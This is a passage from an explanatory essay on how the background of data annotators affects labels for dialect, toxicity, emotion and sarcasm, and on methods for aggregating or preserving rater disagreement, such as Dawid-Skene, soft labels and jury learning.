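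The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a short guideline can change labels than that awareness of dialect changes them. That may be enough for a developer. But the experiment doesn't show that the new labels are more accurate, because the study didn't compare them with the judgments of AAE speakers. Some of the AAE posts were presumably real insults, and raters might have become more lenient towards those too.

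The information about race could also be wrong. The estimated dialect of a post correlated at only 0.21 with whether its writer identified as African American. A note about dialect may also make raters more willing to tolerate a word like "finna" without explaining what it means.

### Young people's posts in Chicago

Outsiders don't always see more hostility than insiders do. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared two pairs of raters who labelled 1,851 posts with images for aggression, loss and substance use. The posts were by Black young people in Chicago, many of whom had ties to gangs. One pair were Black Chicagoans, a community member and an outreach worker, whom the researchers found through a local violence prevention group. The researchers gave them no definitions because they wanted to learn from the pair what counted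 as aggression. The other pair were social work students, one Black and one white, who trained for two weeks, including a week observing 20 of the users.

The two students labelled 2.9% and 4.8% of the posts as aggressive, and the two local experts labelled 13.4% and 20.3%. When the two pairs disagreed about aggression, the experts were the ones who saw it about 95% of the time. Hand gestures explained many of these cases. The experts could tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows affiliation, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. Nothing in the students' labels suggested that gestures mattered, so Patton and colleagues conclude that hiring more people like the students would probably not have revealed their importance.

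The experts found more in some categories but not all. When an image showed a joint and the pairs disagreed about substance use, the students had nearly always applied the label. The students also sometimes misunderstood "asl", which means "as hell" in these posts. For loss, an expert recognised a handmade card as one sent from prison, and both experts knew that the faces in a drawing were local rappers who had been killed. This knowledge is local, so a fluent AAE speaker from Atlanta might have missed both.

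But part of the gap in aggression labels may come from what each pair feared. Patton and colleagues suggest that overlooking a threat could lead to the death of someone the experts knew, while the students may have tried not to reinforce a stereotype about young Black people. These fears could lead two people to set different thresholds for "aggression" even when they understand a post the same way. The study can't separate the effect of these thresholds from that of misread gestures.

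The study also had only four raters, so it is weak evidence about locals and students in general. Its most practical result may be that the disagreements were predictable. After training on 50 posts, a simple model using objects in the images predicted where the pairs would differ with an F1 of about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for a baseline based only on how often they differed. A project with limited expert time could use such a model to choose which posts to send to its experts.

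### Testing whether a rater speaks the dialect

Most projects can't interview every rater, so they need a quick test of which dialect each one speaks. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), a system that rewrites standard American English using the grammar of 50 dialects, includes a test that others have reused. It shows people sentences from linguistics journals and asks whether each is grammatical in their dialect. Accepting a sentence such as "the coffee be cold", which in AAE means that the coffee is always cold, would favour dialects that have this use of "be". Each new question tests the feature that splits the remaining dialects most evenly. Six perfect splits would identify one dialect out of 50, and the quiz takes nine questions on average, so it has few spare questions to catch a careless answer or a lucky guess.

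Zhou, An and colleagues (2025), in *DialectGen*, used this quiz to recruit 17 people to check prompts for image and video generators. Each person's quiz result had to match the dialect they said they spoke. The prompts came in pairs that differed by one word, such as "brand new sneakers" and "brand new kicks". Two speakers of the dialect had to agree that both versions meant the same thing and that the dialect version wasn't ambiguous. This check removed 35.9% of the 6,552 prompts, even though the researchers had taken the words from dictionaries.

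Passing the quiz shows that someone's sense of grammar resembles what linguists have documented. It doesn't show that they know the dialect's vocabulary, which Ziems and colleagues say their system does not cover. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless used the quiz to choose judges of vocabulary. The quiz also doesn't test understanding, because a person can recognise that a sentence is acceptable without knowing exactly what it means, just as the court reporters could write down sentences they couldn't explain. It also doesn't test which words a rater finds insulting.

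The quiz can also exclude people who speak the dialect. Someone who grew up with AAE but was taught at school that it is incorrect might reject sentences they hear every day. In *DialectGen*, the quiz matched each person to at most one dialect, although many people speak more than one and switch between them.

Paraphrasing is a more direct test. A project could show candidates 20 sentences like those in its data, ask what each means, and have several speakers of the dialect mark the answers. The court reporter study did roughly this. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the study's researchers want certification to test court reporters on AAE and that they oppose bringing in translators.

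*DialectGen* also suggests a way to make good use of scarce dialect speakers. Once those speakers had confirmed that two prompts meant the same thing, the researchers could ask anyone whether an image made from the dialect prompt matched the standard prompt. Raters who had never heard of "kicks" could judge whether the picture showed sneakers. This works if the raters' only obstacle is understanding the dialect. It wouldn't work for judging whether a greeting is toxic, because the standard version leaves out the word that people disagree about.

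The same study suggests that AI raters may not solve the problem. Human judges scored the output of gpt-image-1, an OpenAI model from 2025, 22% lower on average when one word in a short prompt came from a dialect. With longer prompts, which gave more context, the drop was 9%. A model that takes "whip" to mean a whip when the writer means a car has made the same mistake as a human outsider, though labelling posts is a different task from drawing pictures, and newer models may do better.

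### When speakers of the dialect disagree

Native speakers also disagree with each other, which is an obvious objection to relying on them. In Patton and colleagues' data, the two local experts disagreed on whether a post was aggressive for 13.4% of posts, compared with 5.7% for the students. The students agreed more often mainly because they rarely used the label. After correcting for chance, the experts agreed more than the students, with a kappa of about 0.53 compared with 0.23 (calculated from the published percentages).

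Even so, at least one expert saw aggression in 23.6% of the posts, while both saw it in only about 10%. If the project had hired just one of them, the number of posts labelled as aggressive could have differed by half depending on which one it chose. Some of this disagreement was error. The experts labelled the whole set within about 48 hours, and in interviews they admitted that they had sometimes picked the wrong label by accident.

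Written text can also leave native speakers uncertain. *Black English for Lawyers*, a primer in the California Law Review, distinguishes "a REAL n*gga" from "a real N*GGA", which differ only in stress. Few people mark stress when they type, so a fluent reader may have to guess which is meant.

A native speaker's reading is still better than an outsider's. If two AAE speakers disagree about whether a joke went too far, the opinion of someone who misunderstood the joke shouldn't count. But their disagreement means one native speaker shouldn't settle the label alone, particularly for a judgment such as "aggressive" or "offensive".

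Asking each rater for a paraphrase as well as a label would help to distinguish misreadings from differences in norms. If an outsider's paraphrase differs from the one most speakers of the dialect give, the project can discard that rater's label for the post. If the paraphrases match but the labels differ, the raters have different norms. Adding more native speakers will then show how common each view is, but not which is correct.

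## How can a dataset keep disagreement instead of voting it away?

A project with conflicting labels for a text has to choose what to store and what to train a system on. Suppose ten raters read this invented message: "You stay playing. I'm finna pull up on you." In AAE it can mean "You're always joking around. I'm about to come and see you", although "pull up on" can also describe a confrontation. Seven of the eight raters who don't speak AAE label the message hostile, and both raters who speak it label the message not hostile.

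| Way of combining the ten labels | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Hostile |
| Soft label (share of all raters who chose "hostile") | 0.70 |
| Both groups weighted equally | 0.44 |
| Dialect speakers only | 0 |

The 0.44 is the average of 7/8 and 0. It gives each dialect speaker four times the weight of each outsider.

Two people are very little evidence, though. If half of all AAE speakers found this message hostile, two speakers picked at random would both disagree with that label a quarter of the time. The ten labels are also only weak evidence that the groups differ. If the three "not hostile" labels had fallen on raters at random, both AAE speakers would have received one about one time in 15. Giving a small group extra weight also magnifies the effect of chance in its members' answers. If one AAE speaker had answered differently, the equally weighted figure would rise from 0.44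 to 0.69, while the soft label would only rise from 0.7 to 0.8.

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish two ways of taking such differences seriously. Weak perspectivism gathers many labels but still reduces them to one, while strong perspectivism keeps them all through training and testing. Their examples show that a majority label can represent the raters poorly. In a study where 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, none of the 13 agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images. In a study of emotion recognition, raters agreed with the majority less than half the time on average.

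Plank makes the more basic request that projects release each rater's labels, even if only for a small part of the data, along with information about the raters and the labelling process. A project that collects several labels per item already has the individual labels, and nobody can reconstruct them from the majority label.

### Estimating each rater's errors

The classic alternative to a simple vote comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the model in modern notation. Every item has one true class, which nobody observes. Each class k has a prevalence, π_k, the share of items that belong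 to it. Each rater j has an error matrix, θ_j, which gives the probability of every possible label for each true class. The probability of the labels y that an item receives is then

P(labels) = Σ_k π_k × Π_j θ_j(k, y_j)

The product covers the raters and the sum covers the classes the item might truly belong to. Nobody knows the true classes or the error rates at the start, so a common way to fit the model is to alternate between them:

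1. Take the majority label of each item as its provisional true class.
2. Compare every rater's labels with the provisional classes to estimate the error matrices and the prevalences.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each class for every item, which gives accurate raters more influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose hostile and harmless messages are equally common and every rater is right 80% of the time. Each "hostile" label multiplies the odds that the message is truly hostile by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each "not hostile" label divides them by 4. Seven "hostile" labels against three "not hostile" ones give odds of 4⁴, or 256 to 1, so the model assigns a 99.6% probability to a label that 70% of the raters chose.

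That would be the right answer if the ten raters erred independently and the message had one true class. But if seven outsiders misread "pull up on" in the same way, their errors aren't independent, and the product in the formula still treats them as seven separate pieces of evidence. If this happens throughout a dataset, refitting can make the problem worse, because the dialect speakers keep departing from the provisional classes, so their estimated error rates rise and their influence falls. The basic model also has only one error matrix per rater for the whole dataset, so it can't represent someone who reads standard English well and AAE badly.

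Later versions fix some of the model's other problems. Pullin and colleagues point out that the usual fitting method often estimates error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as if a rater could never make a particular mistake. Their software instead starts from a weak assumption that raters are right 60% of the time. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add each item's difficulty because the original model doesn't reproduce the pattern of ratings in real data. *Beyond Consensus* describes a 2025 extension, NUTMEG, that estimates a separate answer for each demographic group. If a project had recorded which raters spoke AAE, such a model could return "hostile" for one group and "not hostile" for the other.

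### Training on the split itself

A soft label avoids the assumption of one true class. To train on it, developers usually minimise the cross-entropy between the raters' shares and the system's predicted probabilities:

loss = −Σ_k p_k ln q_k

Here p_k is the share of raters who chose option k, and q_k is the probability the system gives to that option. With the majority label, p is 1 for "hostile" and the loss is −ln q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1. Training therefore pushes the system towards certainty. With the soft label, the loss is

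−(0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q))

which is lowest, at 0.61, when q is exactly 0.7. A system that predicts 0.99 has a loss of 1.39. Developers can get the same effect without changing their software by putting ten copies of the message in the training data, seven labelled hostile and three not. Cabitza and colleagues call this kind of copying the easiest way to keep all the labels.

The 0.7 is an estimate. With ten raters, its standard error is about 0.14, and with three raters per item, the only possible values are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. When Plank reviewed the evidence in 2022, learning directly from individual labels had worked better for images than for language, though there were few studies. Most papers that proposed new methods still tested them against a single gold label, which is a poor test of whether a system has learned about disagreement.

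A soft label also doesn't record who disagreed. Our message would have the same 0.7 if the three dissenters had been outsiders with nothing in common. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) argues that a developer deciding what to do with a disputed comment needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many.

### Predicting each rater separately

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, give another reason to keep each rater's labels separate. Each item usually goes to a different handful of people, so two posts containing the same phrase can get opposite majority labels even if every rater is consistent. In our example, a majority of three raters drawn at random from the ten would say "not hostile" 18% of the time. Stable differences between people therefore appear as random noise in the majority labels used to train a system.

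Their solution is a shared network (BERT, a language model from 2018) with a separate output layer for each rater, like the baseline model in Orlikowski and colleagues' toxicity experiment. Most raters label only a fraction of the items, so the training loss sums errors only over the labels that exist.

They tested this on seven yes-or-no tasks. One was detecting hate speech in 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, with 18 raters in total and about three per post. The other six were detecting emotions in Reddit posts from the GoEmotions dataset. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that GoEmotions had 82 raters and a kappa of only 0.27. The model predicted the majority label at least as well as one trained on majority labels alone. The spread of its predictions also tracked disagreement among raters better than standard measures of uncertainty, so a platform could use it to choose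 which posts to send to a moderator.

In these experiments the researchers still took a majority vote over the predicted labels, so our message would probably be labeled hostile again. But a developer can change the voting rule later without collecting new labels. A separate layer for every rater becomes impractical, however, when thousands of people each label a few items. *Beyond Consensus* describes models that instead learn a short numerical profile of each rater, and *Beyond Majority Voting* groups raters who tend to agree.

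### Choosing a jury

In jury learning, the developer explicitly chooses the voting rule by specifying a jury, for example 12 people of whom half are women and a quarter are Black. The system draws raters from the dataset to fill the seats, predicts how each would score a comment and averages their scores. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result. It can also show how often such juries would decide differently and find the smallest change in membership that would reverse the decision.

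For our message, the expected share of "hostile" votes is 7/8 of the outsiders' share of the seats, so it drops below half once dialect speakers hold more than 43% of the seats. On a jury of 12, five dialect speakers would leave a bare majority for "hostile" on average, and six would reverse it. But with only two dialect speakers in the data, all six seats would hold predictions based on the same two people, so the jury would look balanced without containing any more evidence about how AAE speakers read the message.

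Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with juries that matched the dataset's mix of raters, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Using them changed the decision on 14% of comments. The model that predicted each juror's score had an average error of 0.62, versus 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. The 14% measures how much the choice of jury matters, but not whether the new decisions were better. That depends on whose views should count, which a prediction model can't determine.

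A developer could also choose the jury based on the text. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) does this for offensive language by predicting the ratings of the group that a text targets. If a post insults Muslims, the method predicts how Muslims would rate it, even if they were a small minority of the raters. This makes sense when the question is whether a text offends the people it is about. It would not help with our message, which is addressed to one friend and targets no group. The people best placed to understand the message share the writer's dialect, and a system that looks only for a targeted group would not identify them.

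### Scoring a system without one right answer

If a dataset keeps several answers, accuracy against a gold label no longer makes sense as the only test. Learning with Disagreements, a series of public competitions, has tried alternatives. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict each item's soft label, and the other was to predict each rater's answer.

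Earlier editions scored soft labels by cross-entropy, but the organisers dropped it because of several counterintuitive properties. One problem is that the score depends partly on how divided the raters were. For our message, a perfect prediction of 0.7 still has a cross-entropy of 0.61, while a perfect prediction for a unanimous item has 0.

For unordered labels, the organisers switched to the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. If a system predicts 0.9 for "hostile" and 0.1 for "not hostile", and the actual shares are 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A perfect prediction scores 0. For ratings on a scale, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted votes would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. Predicting a 5 when everyone said 6 therefore gives a smaller distance than predicting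 a 1.

The table gives results for the two larger datasets. Lower numbers are better throughout. One dataset contains 18,778 posts with replies, in nine languages, that raters labeled as ironic or not. The other contains about 7,000 English responses that raters scored from 1 to 6 for sarcasm.

| | Winning team | Most frequent answer every time | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony: soft label (Manhattan distance) | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
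| Irony: individual raters (error rate) | 0.289 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
| Sarcasm: soft label (Wasserstein distance) | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Sarcasm: individual raters (average error as a share of the scale) | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.352 |

A Manhattan distance of 0.422 on a yes-or-no question means that the winning system's estimate of the share of raters who saw irony was off by 21 percentage points on average. Much of that error may be unavoidable, because the irony items have about five raters each. If 30% of all possible raters would call a reply ironic, the share among five of them would differ from 30% by 17 points on average, so even a system that correctly predicted 30% would be scored as 17 points off on average.

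The results for individual raters are more discouraging. The winning system got about 29% of the irony labels wrong, compared with about 32% for a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, an advantage the systems would lack in practice.

The winning team gave a large language model as many of a rater's earlier labels as would fit in its prompt, then asked how that person would label the new item. Those examples produced large gains, while adding the rater's demographics made almost no difference. All three leading teams built their soft labels from these individual predictions, so a developer who only wants the overall split may still do better by modelling each rater. Error rates were much lower on two smaller datasets, but these had only four raters, and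 the leading systems there also used the raters' written explanations.

Another option is to score agreed and disputed questions separately. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) did this with 300 posts about a German state election, all removed by TikTok. Human raters largely agreed on whether a post was political, so the study scored models on that question by F1 against the majority label. Raters often disagreed on whether a post was intolerant, so for that question it compared the predicted share of "intolerant" labels with the human share, using the Brier score (the average squared difference).

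Two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model tied on the political question, with an F1 of 0.95, but the larger one did much worse on intolerance, with a Brier score of 0.31 compared with 0.17. A single accuracy figure for all the questions could have hidden this difference. Larger models did not always do worse, as the largest Qwen model in the study was the best of its family on two of the three disputed questions. Stronger models have appeared since the study.

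### Variation or carelessness?

All these methods risk preserving mistakes, and a system that faithfully reproduces the labels will reproduce the mistakes too. Some raters click the wrong button, hurry because they are paid per item, or change their minds for no reason. *Beyond Consensus* cites 2025 research in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

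The figure helps show which disagreements carelessness could explain. Suppose a rater who sees the same yes-or-no question twice gives different answers 25% of the time, and each answer has the same independent chance of differing from the rater's settled opinion. That chance is then about 15%, since 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 is about 0.25. If all ten raters really thought our message hostile, three or more would still answer that it wasn't about 18% of the time, so a 7–3 split on its own is weak evidence of a real difference. But both dialect speakers would slip on the same message only about 2% of the time.

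Even 2% is about 200 messages in a dataset of 10,000, so a researcher who looked for such splits would find plenty of accidental ones. The evidence would be more convincing if the two speakers repeatedly disagreed with the outsiders on messages containing "pull up on". Asking everyone again later would also help.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a framework for separating these explanations. They treat a label as a measurement, as survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire, and divide the variation into four parts. In our example they would be:

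- Item ambiguity: "pull up on" has a friendly and a threatening sense, so anyone might hesitate.
- Rater tendencies: one outsider may be quick to call any message hostile.
- Momentary error: someone gets distracted and picks the wrong label.
- Interpretive difference: a dialect speaker and an outsider understand the phrase differently, and would do so again tomorrow.

A single round of labels can't separate all four, so Chew and colleagues reanalysed VariErr, a dataset built in two rounds. Four people first labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and explained their labels. Two months later, the same people saw all the labels and explanations, without knowing whose they were, and judged whether each one was valid.

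If a rater later rejects their own label and explanation, the label was probably a mistake by that person's own standards. In the fitted model, a typical rater did this for about 7% of labels. Raters varied a lot, with a rate of about 2% for someone one standard deviation below the typical rater and 21% for someone one standard deviation above. Which sentence pair they were labeling made almost no difference. These figures are rough because there were four raters. The 7% is lower than the 25% above partly because it is easier to accept a label that comes with a reason than to produce the same label again.

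When raters judged everybody's labels, a typical label had about a 90% chance of approval. Approval depended most on how strict the judge was (a standard deviation of 1.08 on the model's scale) and on the item (0.97). The pairing of judge and labeller mattered less (0.48), and the labeller alone made little difference (0.13).

Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement fits individual truths better than one shared truth. The evidence for this seems weaker than they suggest. The items mattered nearly as much as the judges' strictness, and a strict judge may read the sentences exactly as a lenient one does. The effect of particular rater-judge pairs is better evidence, since it could come from people who share an interpretation. But four of the 16 pairs are raters judging their own labels, so the effect may partly reflect people finding their own reasoning convincing. Chew and colleagues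 also warn that two raters might agree because they share a bad shortcut. The reanalysis does show that much of the disagreement was more than momentary slips, which is reason enough to keep it.

Raters tend to be confident even when they disagree. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people do the same kind of sentence task and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. The same people then judged each item again with a photograph in place of the first sentence. Among items where the disagreement changed, there were 391 cases in which a rater kept the same label and gave explanations clear enough to compare. The rater's reason changed in 40% of these cases.

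A distribution of labels can't show such differences. One outsider might call our message hostile because "pull up on you" sounds like a threat, and another because "you stay playing" sounds like an insult. A project would learn much more from their reasons than from the 0.7.

A project can check for carelessness by repeating a small share of the items and asking for a short reason with each label. It should be wary of the common shortcut of removing raters who often disagree with the majority. In our example, that would remove both dialect speakers before any of the seven outsiders who agreed with each other.

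### The writer's missing vote

Suppose a project does all of this but recruits only outsiders. A thousand careful people read the message, seven in eight call it hostile, and they all give the same answer two months later. The soft label of 0.875 is a precise and reliable measure of how outsiders take the message. If the writer was announcing a friendly visit, no one could tell from the distribution. Even the raters who said "not hostile" may have had some other meaning in mind.

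The sarcasm data in the 2025 competition can be used to check for this gap, because the people who wrote the responses also rated how sarcastic their own responses were, on the same scale that four to six observers used. A system could predict the observers' ratings perfectly and still be wrong about what the writer meant.

Adding the writer's label to the others isn't enough either. With the writer as an eleventh rater, the soft label for our message falls only from 0.70 to 0.64. Under the same assumptions as before, Dawid and Skene's model would still give a 98% probability that the message is hostile, and would treat the writer's own answer as a probable mistake.

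## Can other people tell what a writer meant or felt?

Researchers can measure how well outsiders read a text by asking the writer to label it and checking how often other people give the same label. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li and colleagues did this with 729 social media posts by 123 Americans. The writers sent in screenshots of their own posts from the past year and ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed, from a list of 27, or chose "neutral". Six paid raters then labelled each screenshot from the same list. Three were in-group raters, who matched the writer's age band, gender and race, and three were out-group raters, who differed from the writer on at least two of these traits. Five language models also labelled every post.

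### Emotions in social media posts

In the table, the authors' labels are the ground truth. Each figure is an average over the 28 categories, so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group raters | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Out-group raters | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In-group raters scored 0.04 higher than out-group raters but still fell 0.68 short of a perfect score. A perfect score is too high a standard, because authors who labelled their posts a second time would probably not choose all the same labels, though the study didn't test this. Even if an author's second set of labels scored only 0.7 against the first, in-group raters would fall short of that by 0.38, more than nine times their advantage over out-group raters.

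Individual raters show the same pattern. Their average F1 was 0.30 in the in-group and 0.28 in the out-group (p = 0.023). On average, in-group raters found 39% of the emotions an author had reported for a post, and out-group raters found 35%.

The advantage looks much larger in another comparison, where Li and colleagues took a majority vote within each group of three and scored every post separately. The median F1 was 0.29 for the in-group and 0 for the out-group, so on at least half of the posts the out-group's vote matched none of the author's emotions. But a single match can raise a post's score from 0 to 0.29, as it does when the author ticked four emotions and the vote produced three. A small difference in how many posts got one match can therefore move the median that far.

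Some errors were between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement. When Li and colleagues merged the 28 categories into seven broad ones, F1 rose to 0.47 for in-group raters, 0.45 for out-group raters and 0.54 for the models. Even with seven categories, out-group raters often picked a different kind of emotion from the one the writer reported.

Outsiders did best when the author named the feeling or wrote something like "thank you". They did badly on posts with few clues, such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." The author had ticked love, excitement and optimism. A reader might guess the first two, but nothing in the post suggests optimism. Replies from Reddit discussions were also hard, perhaps because raters couldn't see the rest of the conversation.

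### Are the authors' labels reliable?

Some writers labeled their own posts "neutral" when the posts seemed emotional. They may have felt nothing in particular while writing an excited announcement, or they may have answered carelessly, and nobody else can check which. Two of the researchers reviewed all the writers' labels and flagged 9.2% as spurious because they clearly didn't match the posts. They kept these labels in the analysis, since an odd label might still be true.

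These labels can't explain most of the gap. Even if all of them were mistakes and raters matched none of them, removing them would raise the in-group raters' recall from 0.29 to only about 0.32.

The instructions asked writers which emotions their posts expressed, and some of the posts were months old. A writer who had been anxious while writing a cheerful post could reasonably have left out "nervousness". The labels are therefore partly the writers' later readings of their own posts, and the study may be weaker evidence of what people privately felt than its title suggests.

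### Why the models scored higher

The models had the same precision as the in-group raters, so their higher F1 came entirely from recall. They tended to select more emotions per post than the posts' authors did, and they almost never chose "neutral". Authors gave that label to about 46 posts (6.3%), while the models' majority vote gave it to about one. In-group raters matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity.

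Selecting more emotions without losing precision is an advantage, but it may reflect effort as much as understanding. The human raters chose from 28 categories, spent about a minute on each post and earned $2 for a batch of five to ten posts. At that pace, a rater may stop after the most obvious emotion.

Li and colleagues also told the models the author's age group, gender and race. F1 changed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.0095), but the median stayed at 0.4, so the practical benefit was minimal. They didn't test shuffled profiles as a control.

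All five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier, and today's models are far more capable. A better model might detect cues that these missed, but it couldn't identify a writer's feeling if the post contains no sign of it.

### Missed and imagined sarcasm

Sarcasm allows a simpler test, because the question has a yes-or-no answer and writers usually know whether they were being sarcastic. For the iSarcasm dataset, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one sarcastic tweet and three other tweets that they had already posted. The writers also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it without sarcasm, which makes a careless label easier to spot. Three outside raters then judged each tweet in the test set. (*SarcasmBench* (2024) describes a later competition, iSarcasmEval, that also took its labels from the writers.)

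By majority vote, the raters missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets (30%) and labeled 50 of the other 372 as sarcastic. One sarcastic tweet in the dataset thanked somebody "for being so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings". According to the writer, an author at a book signing had berated them and accused them of lying about their travel plans. Anyone who wasn't there could easily take the thanks as sincere.

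Oprea and Magdy point out that 45% of the tweets raters thought were sarcastic (50 of 111) weren't meant that way. This figure depends heavily on the share of tweets that were sarcastic. Raters wrongly flagged 13% of the non-sarcastic tweets, which outnumbered the sarcastic ones by more than four to one. If half the tweets had been sarcastic, the same raters would have been wrong about only 16% of those they called sarcastic, compared with 78% if one in 20 had been.

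The 30% miss rate may be too low, though it doesn't depend on the mix of sarcastic and other tweets. A linguist checked the sarcastic tweets and rejected those with unclear or unjustified explanations. In all, 459 of the 1,236 sarcastic tweets that people submitted were left out of the dataset, compared with one of the 3,708 others. If the linguist tended to reject sarcasm that outsiders find hard to see, the remaining tweets were easier to recognize as sarcastic.

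*Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019), an earlier comparison, found a higher miss rate. It examined 407 tweets from an existing dataset that their writers had posted with tags such as #sarcasm. Raters had seen the tweets without these tags and had labelled 217 (53%) as not sarcastic. This probably overstates how often readers miss sarcasm. Writers may add the tag because the joke isn't clear without it, and some use it to talk about sarcasm ("#sarcasm annoys me!").

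### Readers who share the writer's background

*The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (Oprea and Magdy, 2020) tested whether readers notice more sarcasm when they share the writer's background. It used tweets by 30 British women and 30 American men, all aged 25 to 34. Each writer again supplied one sarcastic tweet and three others. Three readers of the writer's age, gender and country judged each tweet, as did three who differed from the writer on all of these. The percentages below were calculated from the published precision and recall.

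| Writers | Readers | Sarcastic tweets missed | Other tweets called sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| British women, 25–34 | Same background | 37% | 11% |
| British women, 25–34 | American men over 45 | 38% | 25% |
| American men, 25–34 | Same background | 49% | 20% |
| American men, 25–34 | British women over 45 | 53% | 28% |

Readers who shared the writer's background missed nearly as much sarcasm as other readers, but they less often saw sarcasm where none was intended. In Li and colleagues' study, by contrast, in-group raters found significantly more of the author's emotions but did not make significantly fewer false guesses. If sharing a background simply improved understanding, both kinds of error should have fallen in both studies. Some of the difference may come from how readily different people say that sarcasm or an emotion is present.

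Oprea and Magdy also varied the readers' traits one at a time. Age mattered for the British women's tweets but not for the American men's. Fluent readers whose first language wasn't English had significantly lower precision on both sets of tweets. The abstract lists country as an influential trait, but the results show no significant effect. Young American women recognised young American men's sarcasm better than other young American men did (63% compared with 51%). That result (p = 0.034) could easily be chance, because the study made 60 comparisons, and about three would come out significant even if background made no difference.

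In a second round, readers got a link to each tweet and could look at the surrounding tweets and the writer's profile. Readers with the same background as the British women missed 28% of the sarcasm instead of 37%, but they also wrongly marked more tweets as sarcastic, and their F1 stayed at 0.64. Outsiders gained more, with F1 rising from 0.53 to 0.60 for American men over 45 reading the same tweets. A project that can't recruit people like the writer may get much of the same benefit by showing raters the conversation around a post.

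### A fair test of the in-group advantage

Psychologists have studied the in-group advantage for much longer, mostly with faces and voices. Elfenbein and Ambady (2002), in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*, combined earlier studies and found that people everywhere recognise emotions better than chance, but are on average 9.3 percentage points more accurate when the person expressing them is from their own national, ethnic or regional group. For photographs of posed faces, *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, from How Emotions Are Made, gives the same analysis's average scores as just under 80% within a culture and 68% across cultures.

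With these photographs, sharing a culture removes 12 of an outsider's 32 points of error, or more than a third. In Li and colleagues' study, sharing three traits removed only 0.04 of 0.72, or about an eighteenth. One likely reason for the smaller reduction is that a posed face is designed to show one emotion clearly, while a post may show several or none. Another is that all of the post authors and raters were recruited in the United States. Elfenbein and Ambady found that the advantage of sharing a culture was smaller between groups with more exposure to each other, including groups that live in the same country. They also found that majority groups judged minorities less accurately than minorities judged them, which matters for any project whose raters come mostly from the majority. Li and colleagues had too few people in each group to test this.

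In *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage in Judging Emotions*, Matsumoto (2002) objected that most of the studies couldn't show an in-group advantage, because in 66 of the 97, several cultures judged a single set of expressions. Matsumoto's own data show why this is a problem. The table gives the share of judges who recognised fear.

| | American judges | Japanese judges |
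|---|---|---|
| **Caucasian faces** | 72% | 32% |
| **Japanese faces** | 83% | 44% |

The Americans were 41 points ahead on the Caucasian faces and 39 points ahead on the Japanese faces, so they were more likely to choose the intended answer whoever was in the picture. Averaging the in-group's results on the two sets (+41 and −39) leaves an in-group advantage of about one point. A study that used only the Caucasian faces might have called the whole 41-point lead an in-group advantage. A fair test therefore needs expressions and judges from both groups.

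When Matsumoto kept only the studies with a balanced design, the average advantage fell from 9.3 points to 3.0. The 95% interval ran from −2 to 9 points, so the true advantage could be zero or almost as large as the original estimate. On a second measure of effect size, the balanced studies gave 0.24, close to the original 0.25. Matsumoto reduced this to 0.09 by leaving out two studies with very large effects. The case for calling the advantage "negligible" is weaker than the case for requiring a balanced design.

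Matsumoto also required that the expressions from both groups be physically equivalent, with the same facial muscles moving to the same degree. This isolates differences in how people judge, but it also removes differences in how the groups express themselves, which may be where the advantage comes from. Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues (2004), in *Hemifacial differences in the in-group advantage in emotion recognition*, had people from the United States, India and Japan judge faces from all three countries, using images built from only the left or only the right half of each face. The in-group advantage was larger for the left-half images, which supports the idea that it depends on subtle differences in expression and not only on bias among the judges. A later meta-analysis, *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (2021), found the advantage in voices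 too, and it grew with the cultural distance between speaker and listener.

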